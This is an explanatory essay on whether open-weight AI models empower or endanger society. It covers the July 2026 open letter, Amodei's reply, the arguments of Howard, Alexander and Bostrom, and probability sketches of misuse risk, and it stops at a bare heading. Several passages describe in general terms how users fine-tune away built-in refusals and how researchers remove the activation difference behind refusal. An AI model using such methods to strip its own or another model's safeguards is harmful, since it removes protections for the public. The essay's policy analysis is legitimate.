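# Would openly shared powerful AI empower society or endanger it? The disagreement over trusting people and institutions

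## What does it mean to share a powerful AI system openly, and who has to be trusted?

The debate over openly shared AI is about who should hold the most capable systems. A developer can keep a system on its own computers and let the public send it requests, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can also publish the system, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. Supporters of publication think society is safer when many people have powerful tools, partly because people can study them and use them for defence, and partly because nobody then has a capability that everyone else lacks. Opponents expect a few of those many people to do serious harm, on purpose or through carelessness, and think a few may be enough to endanger society. Elizabeth Seger, who directs digital policy research at the London think tank Demos, said on a Carnegie Council podcast that both sides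 face a problem of control, because closed systems leave control with a handful of large companies and open ones may pass it to malicious people.

### Weights and degrees of access

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called *weights*. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they store much of what the model has learned. Seger compares the weights to a music file, which is a meaningless string of digits until a player turns it into sound. The player corresponds to the inference code, the software that runs the model. Anyone who has both the weights and the inference code can run the model without the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Training one of the largest models from scratch can cost billions of dollars, according to Seger, while fine-tuning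 needs relatively little data and computing power.

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download. A *closed* model is one that outsiders can use only through a service its developer controls, or not at all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the two by whether the weights are available, regardless of what else the developer discloses.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", though people often use it when they mean only open weights. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, complains about this confusion in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Software counts as open source if it meets ten established criteria, and CSET points out that some downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama 2, have licences that depart from these criteria. An open-source model should also come with enough code and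 information for outsiders to study how it was made, though experts still disagree about how much is enough.

Between a model that never leaves the company and one that anybody can rebuild there are several steps.

| Degree of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted service | Send requests through an app or a programming interface | Weights, filters, usage records, the power to cut a user off |
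| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a custom version without holding the weights | The same |
| Open weights, restricted licence | Download, run and alter the model, within legal terms | Legal claims, and often the training data and code |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The same, for almost any purpose | Often the training data and code |
| Open source, strict sense | Study and modify the model with its code and development history | Little or nothing |

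A single company can have models at several of these steps at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a hosted service and its gpt-oss-120b as an unrestricted open-weight model. A developer can also use *staged release*, moving one model along the steps over time and opening it after a period of study.

Seger points out that most of the feared harms require only the weights, because fine-tuning is enough to turn a model to a bad purpose. But many of the research benefits also require the training code and documentation, which open-weight developers often withhold. Her point holds for science and auditing, but less well for businesses, which mostly want to run a model cheaply on their own machines and adapt it to their own data. The weights and inference code are enough for that.

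### No recall and no monitoring

Two properties set an open release apart from every kind of hosted access, and most of the dispute follows from them.

First, nobody can take back weights once they are published. If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous ability, it can tighten a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but every copy of the old one still works. Copies also spread fast. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven hosting companies already offering it.

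The second is that the developer cannot see what people do with the model. On a hosted service, the developer can read requests, notice a pattern and close an account. When people download the model, the developer gets no record of how they use it. Safeguards are also weaker, because users can train away the refusals built into the weights, and the developer's filters and monitoring stay on its own servers. CSET adds that oversight then depends on users being open about what they do, and those with bad intentions will not volunteer that information.

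A very large model is, for a while, harder for people to run themselves and easier to monitor. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, far beyond a home computer, so most people who use it will do so through a hosting company that could monitor their use. In the first months, only organisations with serious hardware can run it themselves. This barrier has tended to fall quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best systems within a year of those systems' release.

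### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones determines how long a new capability stays with a few companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. The gap in the later period was 8 points on Epoch's general index of capability, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch found a longer lag of six to seven months in computer security.

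A newer study, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. It matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

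Such figures may understate how far open models lag. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that some of this may come from hosting companies running the open models badly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a wide gap on another index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. It forecast that tighter chip controls and new defences against *distillation* (training one model on the outputs of another) could stretch the lag of Chinese models to nine months. The measurements so far suggest a lag of three to six months on public tests, and possibly twice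 that on tests the developers have not seen. If this continues, models that can do what only a few companies' models can do today will be available for download within about a year.

### The exchange of July 2026

The dispute took its present form in the second half of July 2026. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Fortune (2026), which called it the largest open-weight language model then available. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which Moonshot promised to publish within days. In Moonshot's own tests, the model generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights makes commercial sense because a company short of chips can let other firms run its model for customers on their own computers.

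Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that investors were alarmed and that officials in Washington had raised the possibility of acting against Chinese models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25 signatories that day, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and about 270 by late August.

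Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights.

Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the dispute over their two texts suggested. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace. Both want narrowly targeted legal remedies for abusive distillation.

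They disagree about whether openness helps safety. The signatories argue that closed models are not safe by default, because thieves can steal them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few such models also creates single points of failure. Open weights, in their view, let many researchers look for flaws and build safeguards, as open-source programmers have done for ordinary software, and give defenders tools comparable to those attackers use.

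Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while defending a population takes years even in the best case. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for such dangers before release.

Neither side proves its case in these texts. The signatories' argument about defenders shows that defenders need strong models, but not that everyone needs the weights. Amodei attributes to the signatories the view that openness *necessarily* makes safeguards easier to develop, but on safety in general they write only that it "may be" among the most important paths. The two sides still disagree about where to place the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Amodei wants evidence before release,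 and he has a reason to, because a release can't be recalled if harm appears later.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang promoted the letter, sells chips to whoever runs open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that White House adviser David Sacks and others had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business. Amodei concedes that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denies that this was ever his aim. These interests don't change how good either side's arguments are, but they do affect how much to trust claims that rest on someone's word.

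### Who has to be trusted

To trust someone is to rely on them when they could harm you, expecting that they are able and willing not to. A company may sincerely want to keep its weights from criminals but lack the skill to do it, and a very able programmer may mean harm. Someone is *trustworthy* if they really have both the ability and the goodwill, whether or not anyone trusts them. People sometimes trust those who do not deserve it and distrust those who do, so a poll showing that the public distrusts AI companies would not show that the companies are unreliable. Checks reduce the need for trust because someone who can inspect a laboratory's records, or sue it, depends less on its good intentions.

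Among millions of users, some will be untrustworthy. Supporters of open release therefore have to trust that most people will use the model decently and with reasonable care, and that society's defences will contain what the rest attempt. Those defences depend on people, such as the engineers who repair software and the officials who watch for outbreaks, who must be both able and willing to do their jobs. Open release also requires some trust in the developer. Landay warns that users of an open-weight model may not know what went into it, or whether it could send their data elsewhere. The public also relies on the developer's judgement that the model was fit to publish, and nobody can correct that judgement after release.

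Restricting access to a powerful AI system means trusting fewer people with much more. Developers have to keep their safeguards working and refrain from exploiting a capability that others lack. Governments have to supervise the developers competently and not use the same systems against their own citizens or rivals. Security also has to prevent theft, because a thief who copies the weights gets everything an open release would have given him, while the public's defenders get nothing. Restriction in one country also depends on developers in others. An American rule would not bind the Chinese company Moonshot, and with open models a few months behind, it would delay open access to similar capabilities by roughly that long.

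Under open release, some users will almost certainly have bad intentions, so safety depends on how much damage one such person can do. Restriction carries only the possibility of a malicious or incompetent gatekeeper, but that gatekeeper would have far more power than any single user. Neither policy addresses Amodei's greatest fear, an authoritarian government that trains a powerful model in secret and gives it only to its army and police, because such a government wouldn't need anyone else's weights and wouldn't publish its own.

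Few participants want everything open or everything closed. Seger calls this a false choice because a rule for the most capable models need not apply to small ones, and a developer can later open what it first keeps closed. The State of AI reported that Huang, in the post that launched his campaign for the letter, wrote that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier. OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models but reserve their strongest systems for their own services. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot limited its open model by removing cybersecurity data from its training to reduce malicious use. The article cites Moonshot's own figures, in which the published model solves 81% of the problems on a hard security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

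## Why do some hold that society is safer when everyone has the technology?

The belief that wide access is itself a protection predates the open letter of July 2026. OpenAI started from this belief when it launched as a non-profit on 11 December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion. OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The wording was slightly more cautious at first. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) included a copy posted on launch day that reads "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording the next day. The page on OpenAI's website now lacks "safely".

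### OpenAI's founders and their first critics

Elon Musk, one of the co-chairs, told the journalist Steven Levy that he thought the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have a superpower that others lacked. Levy asked whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil". Sam Altman, the other co-chair, replied that most people are good and together restrain those who are not. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI far stronger than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

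The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He doubted that anyone would be able to "use" a superhuman system. He imagined a careful developer, Dr. Good, who works out how to build one but wants to test it for years. If Dr. Good publishes his findings, a careless rival, Dr. Amoral, can download them and switch on the machine the same day. Alexander argued that open publication therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how fast AI advances.

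Alexander's objection depends on two conditions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from animal-level to far beyond human ability in about a month. The other is that designers find it hard to make such a system do what they meant. He granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, OpenAI's plan makes the most sense. Since then, competing companies have released a long succession of models, with open ones a few months behind, which looks more like slow progress than a hard takeoff. A sudden leap could still come later, and the record so far is little evidence of whether people could control the result.

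He also thought OpenAI was guarding against a fairly mild danger. He expected the government to break up any company that grew too strong with AI, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft. Supporters of open release often disagree, because they fear that the owner of a powerful enough AI could defy the government.

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander by pointing to the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would require. This was a better answer then than it is now. In 2015 OpenAI promised to share papers, code and patents, and a careless reader would still have had to pay to train a model, whereas someone who downloads weights gets a model that is already trained.

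Alexander's post had an effect inside OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent it to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world (Internal Tech Emails, *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk*, 2026). On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) later cited this exchange in its legal dispute with Musk. So within a month of the launch, two of the founders had privately agreed that the policy of sharing would not extend to the most powerful systems. Their agreement doesn't refute Altman's argument about Dr. Evil, but it shows that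 they did not rely on it where the stakes were highest.

AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) described the division and called the fear of concentrated power justified. In a longer analysis, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that sharing code and research makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But sharing also tightens the race between developers. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the system works, a developer with a long lead can wait and stay ahead, while one whose rivals are close behind would lose its lead.

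Bostrom was also sceptical that many AIs would hold one another in check. Systems built on the same published design may share the same flaw. Even if the AIs did balance one another, humans might not benefit. He observed that competition among many humans did little for the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the fullest case for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), published on 10 July 2023. He was responding to a white paper on regulating frontier AI, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI and Google, and to the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act. Both would have set safety standards for developing general-purpose models as well as for using them. His argument runs roughly as follows.

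1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that it will never help someone do harm.
2. A law that demands safety from the model itself must therefore keep the model from the public and offer people only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.
3. Those who have the full model can do far more than those who have the service. They can fine-tune it, study and change its weights, and use it to build the next model faster.
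4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, everyone who wants money or power will need the full model. Some will train their own. Others will steal one, bribe or blackmail an employee, or work their way into the companies that hold models and the government offices that oversee them.
5. Restriction therefore ends with the rich and the unscrupulous holding the most powerful technology there is, while everyone else goes without. Howard thinks such a gap is unstable, because large differences in power have historically led to violence and to the subjection of whole societies.

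He also argues that if AI reaches a limit and remains an ordinary technology, the rules are unnecessary, and the worst they do is give established companies some undeserved protection. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he thinks the rules create the gap he fears.

Howard moves too quickly from the lack of a guarantee to the narrow service. Regulators approve cars and medicines when they judge the remaining danger acceptable, without any guarantee that nobody will misuse them. The passage he quotes from the white paper says only that it "may be prudent" to hold back potentially dangerous capabilities from open release until safe deployment is feasible. Such a rule could leave most models open. His point is stronger for the few models it would restrict, because any user may retrain an open model, so its developer can never give the same assurances as for a closed one.

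The dilemma also leaves out the cases in between. A model might be able to help someone turn a virus into a weapon, to use Amodei's example, without making its owner more powerful than a state. Restricting that model could prevent harm, and the company that kept it would gain an advantage but not control of society.

If AI becomes immensely powerful, a malicious person with the full model will be immensely powerful too. Howard has given a reason to fear restriction in that case, but he has not shown that openness would be less dangerous. Publishing the weights also would not completely close the gap in power. Bostrom noted that once everybody has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and influence then follows existing wealth and political power more closely. A company with a data centre can run thousands of copies of a model that most citizens could not run at all.

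Howard would regulate how people use AI instead of how developers make it. He would hold users liable for harm, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect things such as chemical laboratories and DNA printers directly. He concedes that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but says it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers. Much of this would be useful under any policy. His justification is less convincing. He says that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But he also expects thieves to go after models, and a developer who trains a dangerous one has made something worth stealing. Liability also deters only people who expect to be caught and have something to lose, and it comes too late for victims if the harm is large enough.

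### How far to trust ordinary people

Howard prefers openness even if the models are dangerous, because he writes that "most people are not Bad Guys" and expects most of them to use the models to create and to protect. He also thinks that if the world's specialists in computer security, biological weapons and manipulation all had full access and shared their work, they would find and counter more threats than a handful of people at one company could.

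Howard compares this to the Enlightenment, when thinkers asked what would happen if everyone had an education and a vote. Earlier societies had mostly kept such powers for an elite, supposedly to keep everyone else safe. The philosopher Joseph de Maistre, an opponent of the Enlightenment, thought that people left to themselves are "too wicked to be free". Howard believes history has proved him wrong.

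The comparison with voting is weaker than it looks, because an election adds up millions of choices and a few malicious voters change almost nothing. A person who uses a model to attack someone can do harm alone, however many others use it well. Education is a closer parallel, since it also gives individuals abilities they can use as they like. Societies have gained enormously by spreading it, but countries that teach chemistry to all their children still restrict explosives and nerve agents. Opponents of open release don't have to share de Maistre's low opinion of humanity, since they can think well of almost everyone and still worry about a few.

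Howard also draws on disaster research, particularly on "elite panic", which he describes as elites' tendency to assume that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster and need controlling. The writer Rebecca Solnit, in an interview excerpted in Schneier's *Elite Panic*, credits the sociologists Caron Chess and Lee Clarke with coining the term. Clarke and Chess's *Elites and Panic* (2008) discusses officials who fear that the public will panic, officials who cause panic, and officials who panic themselves. Clarke and Chess drew on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States and called their argument "evocative, not definitive".

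People in a disaster often help one another, sometimes at the risk of their own lives, contrary to what films suggest. Solnit says that cautious research from the 1950s onwards left the leading sociologists of disaster with great confidence in human nature and a deep distrust of institutional authority. In *Metaphors Matter*, Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski (2006) found that the media greatly exaggerated the looting and lawlessness after Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, describing it first as civil unrest and later as something like urban warfare. They argue that this coverage reinforced calls for a larger military role in disasters. Solnit goes further in her interview with Karlin, *Rebecca Solnit on How Disasters Can Move Us*, and blames the failures after Katrina on authorities who believed the myths about human nature and acted on them.

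The passage Howard quotes from Solnit describes how the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City turned people against one-party rule and revived civil society, which is not the point he uses it to make. The New Inquiry's *devouring babies raw and tearing up grandmothers with our bare hands* includes the sentences before it, in which Solnit says that elites have long feared an urban uprising and calls this "a valid fear". She means that the powerful have good reason to worry about their own position in a crisis. That fits Howard's suspicion that some people want control for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the public is safe with a dangerous tool.

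Disaster research applies only partly to AI. In an earthquake or a flood, the danger comes from outside the population, and researchers study how most people behave. The danger of AI misuse comes from the worst few people within the population, and studies of typical behaviour can't reveal what they will do. The anthrax attacks are the closest of these cases to misuse, but Clarke and Chess used them to study how elites and the public respond, not how often people will attempt such a crime. Disaster research does give reason to expect the public to cooperate after an attack, which would help society recover, and to doubt officials who say that people need controlling for their own good.

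### What researchers can do with the weights

Howard's claim about experts depends partly on what they can learn from an open model but not from a hosted service. A service returns text, while someone with the weights can also record a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and change them to see what happens. For example, to find out what makes a model refuse dangerous requests, a researcher can compare its activations on harmless and harmful questions, remove the difference, and check whether the model still refuses. The researcher can also retrain the model to see whether its safeguards survive. Because the original weights stay the same, another laboratory can repeat the experiment years later, whereas a company may alter or withdraw a hosted model at any time.

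Howard cites research groups at Stanford and Princeton who warned that outsiders may not find the flaws in a closed model before those flaws cause harm. He also makes a good point about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have justified building very capable models partly by saying that nobody can understand the dangers of AI without access to the best systems. If that is true, scientists who don't work for these companies need access too.

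But finding a fault in a model does not correct it. When a researcher finds a hole in an open-source web server, the people who run the server want the repair because the hole endangers them. A dangerous ability in a model mostly endangers people other than those running it. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version, and may learn from the published research how to remove the remaining safeguards. The experiments above also require only that researchers have the weights, which a developer could give to selected laboratories rather than to everyone, as long as it did not exclude its critics.

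### If copying cannot be stopped

Howard says that restriction will concentrate power, but also that nobody can stop the weights from spreading. These claims are in tension, because a model that everybody can copy gives no one a monopoly. He answers that the "haves" would include governments, organised crime, people who get a copy from a friend inside a company, and people who find one on the dark web, while the "have-nots" would be everyone who obeys the law.

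This changes the argument and probably improves it. A group that large is hardly a small elite. Howard describes a rule that keeps the technology from honest people while others go on using it. How serious that is depends on how well the companies guard their models. With perfect security, the power would stay with the companies and whoever controls them. If leaks were common, criminals would have the full model while hospitals and small businesses had only the service. A model stolen by one government and kept secret might be worse than either, since the public would neither have it nor know who did. Still, a restriction that delayed criminals by a few months could be worth having if defenders used the time.

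Some of Howard's 2023 forecasts can now be partly tested. He thought rules on computing power were impossible to enforce because people all over the world could train a model together on their home computers. He pointed out that gamers owned more computing capacity than AI companies used, though he admitted that organising them would be difficult. The leading open-weight models of 2026 came from companies such as Moonshot, not from groups of home users. Training also became more expensive. Howard put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million, which he thought even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford, but the largest models can now cost billions. Fewer organisations can therefore train their own, which makes his worry about concentration more serious. It also means a government could supervise frontier training without watching every home computer, which weakens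 his claim that control would require surveillance of everyone.

He also warned that access to open models was "at grave risk". In July 2023 the best open models matched the cheaper commercial models but not GPT-4. Open models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so people have so far kept the access he feared they would lose.

Howard wrote "We have time", citing an analysis by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. Nobody can know yet whether that forecast is right, but societies may have to deal with dangerous abilities long before AI transforms the whole economy. Moonshot already took the danger seriously enough to leave cybersecurity data out of its open model's training.

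Altman and Howard both expect the well-meaning majority to contain the rest, and sometimes it can. One programmer who finds a flaw and publishes a fix may stop thousands of attackers from exploiting the flaw. The majority offers much less protection when the damage happens before anyone notices or when no remedy exists. Society can usually contain a criminal partly because one person can do only so much harm. If a model greatly increases that harm, potential victims will not be protected by their greater numbers unless the model also helps them prevent the harm or recover from it.

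## Could a few bad or careless users outweigh everyone else?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in Global Policy in 2019, Bostrom described a world in which the well-meaning majority could not contain the rest. The paper concerns technology in general and mentions AI only briefly as a possible danger, but the usual case against open release has the same structure: if enough people have a powerful enough tool, someone will use it to do terrible harm.

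### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have both good and bad effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

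Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knew no terrorist group had ever had one. If some metal, glass and a battery had been enough, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the excluded physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. One person could not have destroyed civilisation, but Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred or delusion, for extortion, or just to see what would happen.

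The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines this condition by three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes, even crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
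2. No mechanism reliably solves the gravest problems between states, especially where their vital security is at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many mostly want things like money, status and comfort, but a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

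The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in that time that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. An AI model could add to the danger without being that destructive itself, by giving many people the skill to use another dangerous technology.

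### The chance of at least one success

Bostrom says that the existence of enough destroyers "almost follows from the law of large numbers" if any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause such destruction. A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose each of *n* people has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, and that they act independently. Each of them causes no disaster with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them cause none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

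1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The figures below are invented, and assume that each user has a one-in-a-million chance per year of succeeding if nobody intervenes.

| Number of users | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | The same, if defences stop nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

With a million users, the 999,999 who mean well do not lower the 63% chance of disaster unless some of them help stop the attacker. Defences that stop nine attempts in ten cut that chance to 9.5% a year, but they make a much smaller difference with ten million users. They may also only postpone the disaster, since a 9.5% annual chance adds up to 63% over ten years.

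However, the number of users can be a misleading measure of risk. A popular hosted chatbot may have far more users than a downloadable model of the same ability. Publishing the weights matters mainly because it removes the developer's filters and monitoring, which raises *p* for anyone who wants to misuse the model.

The formula also wrongly assumes that attackers are independent of one another. They may all depend on the same method, which either works or doesn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a workable method exists. If it does, each of the million users has a ten-in-a-million chance of succeeding with it, and otherwise nobody can succeed. The average chance per user is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster is now about 10% instead of 63%. Defences that stop nine attempts in ten would lower it only to about 6%, because if the method works there will be many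 attempts. Attackers may also imitate one another. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack of this kind, the idea would occur to far more people.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls such methods "recipes for ruin" if they are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. He thinks much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk is about whether they exist. To show how a civilisation could be unaware of one, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide normally smothers flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so someone who understood the chemistry could set the whole landscape alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark. The inhabitants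 could have learned little about this danger from their safe past. Nielsen adds that whether a recipe works depends on circumstances as well as the laws of physics. A pathogen can cause a pandemic in a population without immunity and fail in one that has it, so societies can sometimes make a recipe stop working.

The size of the harm matters just as much. It is nearly certain that someone will commit murder in every large country this year, yet none bans kitchen knives for that reason. A 63% chance of one more murder would be a very weak argument against publishing a useful model, while the same chance of a pandemic would be an overwhelming one. For smaller harms, it makes sense to compare the expected damage with the benefits of release, including the attacks that defenders prevent by using the model. The formula is decisive only if a single success would be unacceptable. In *Metatechnological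 mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that one person would usually be enough. He argues that even very accessible technologies probably require some minimum number of people working together. Conspirators have to find and trust one another, which gives the police more chances to catch them. But this offers little reassurance if a model can do the accomplices' work.

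Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be attackers, the "apocalyptic residual", would help much. He estimates that halving it would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers a future technology would require. If there were 8,000 would-be attackers, reducing them to 4,000 would prevent a catastrophe only if it required more than 4,000 attackers but no more than 8,000. If the number required is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from one attacker upwards, the risk falls by only about 8%.

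This holds if anyone who wants to cause destruction can do so. If most attackers fail, halving their chance of success lowers the risk much more. With a million users, the risk falls from 63% to 39%, or from 9.5% to just under 5% with the defences in the table. The value of an imperfect safeguard therefore depends on how often people who want to kill on this scale can do it.

### How many people would, and how many could

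Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. Worldwide, that would be more than 8,000 people. He doesn't base the one-in-a-million figure on any survey or count of attacks. He notes that malicious hackers already act from some of the same motives, including extortion, ideology and curiosity, but that far fewer of them would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

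Some groups have wanted to kill on a large scale. Bostrom names al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Aum had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring many more. The death toll would probably have been far higher if the sarin had been purer and the attackers had used something better than punctured plastic bags to spread it. Aum had also tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as anyone knows these attempts killed nobody. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain, nearly harmless to people. Despite its resources, the sect failed at practical steps such as obtaining a dangerous strain, producing enough of it and dispersing it effectively.

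The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 show that one person can have both the ability and the desire to do harm. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, but he died before the case could be tested at trial. The attack was far from a catastrophe, and the sender may not have intended one.

Attempts on this scale are so rare that estimates of how often intent and ability coincide rest on only a handful of cases. A clean record doesn't help much either. Suppose no small group has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon for 50 years. If the true chance were 2% a year, there would still be about a 36% chance of such a record. At 6% a year the chance would be less than 5%, which gives some reason to doubt a risk that high. But we can't use the record to distinguish a risk of 2% a year from one close to zero.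 The record also leaves out people who wanted to attack but never tried because they knew they lacked the skill, and AI might help these people most.

It therefore helps to split *p* into the chance that someone wants to cause a disaster and the chance that such a person can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one user in a million wants to cause one in a given year, and that one in a thousand of those would succeed. Among a million users, the annual chance of a disaster is then about 0.1%. If an AI model raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 9.5%, even though no more users want to cause a disaster than before.

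This possibility is part of why Amodei fears biological weapons. He writes in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that most individual bad actors are disturbed people who behave unpredictably. The unskilled among them might gain the most from AI, because it could supply the expertise they lack. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (February 2026) quotes the essay at length.

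An attacker needs more than expertise. A disturbed person would still have to obtain materials, work patiently for months, recover from failed experiments and avoid notice, and the condition that makes someone want to kill strangers may also make these things harder. A model can't do the lab work, but it can explain why an experiment went wrong and encourage someone who would otherwise give up. Experiments on *uplift*, the measured gain in a person's ability to do a task when an AI system helps, can show how much a model adds to volunteers' skill. They can't show how many people want to do harm, or whether those people would persist as long as the volunteers, so even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave *p* uncertain.

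### Harm that nobody intends

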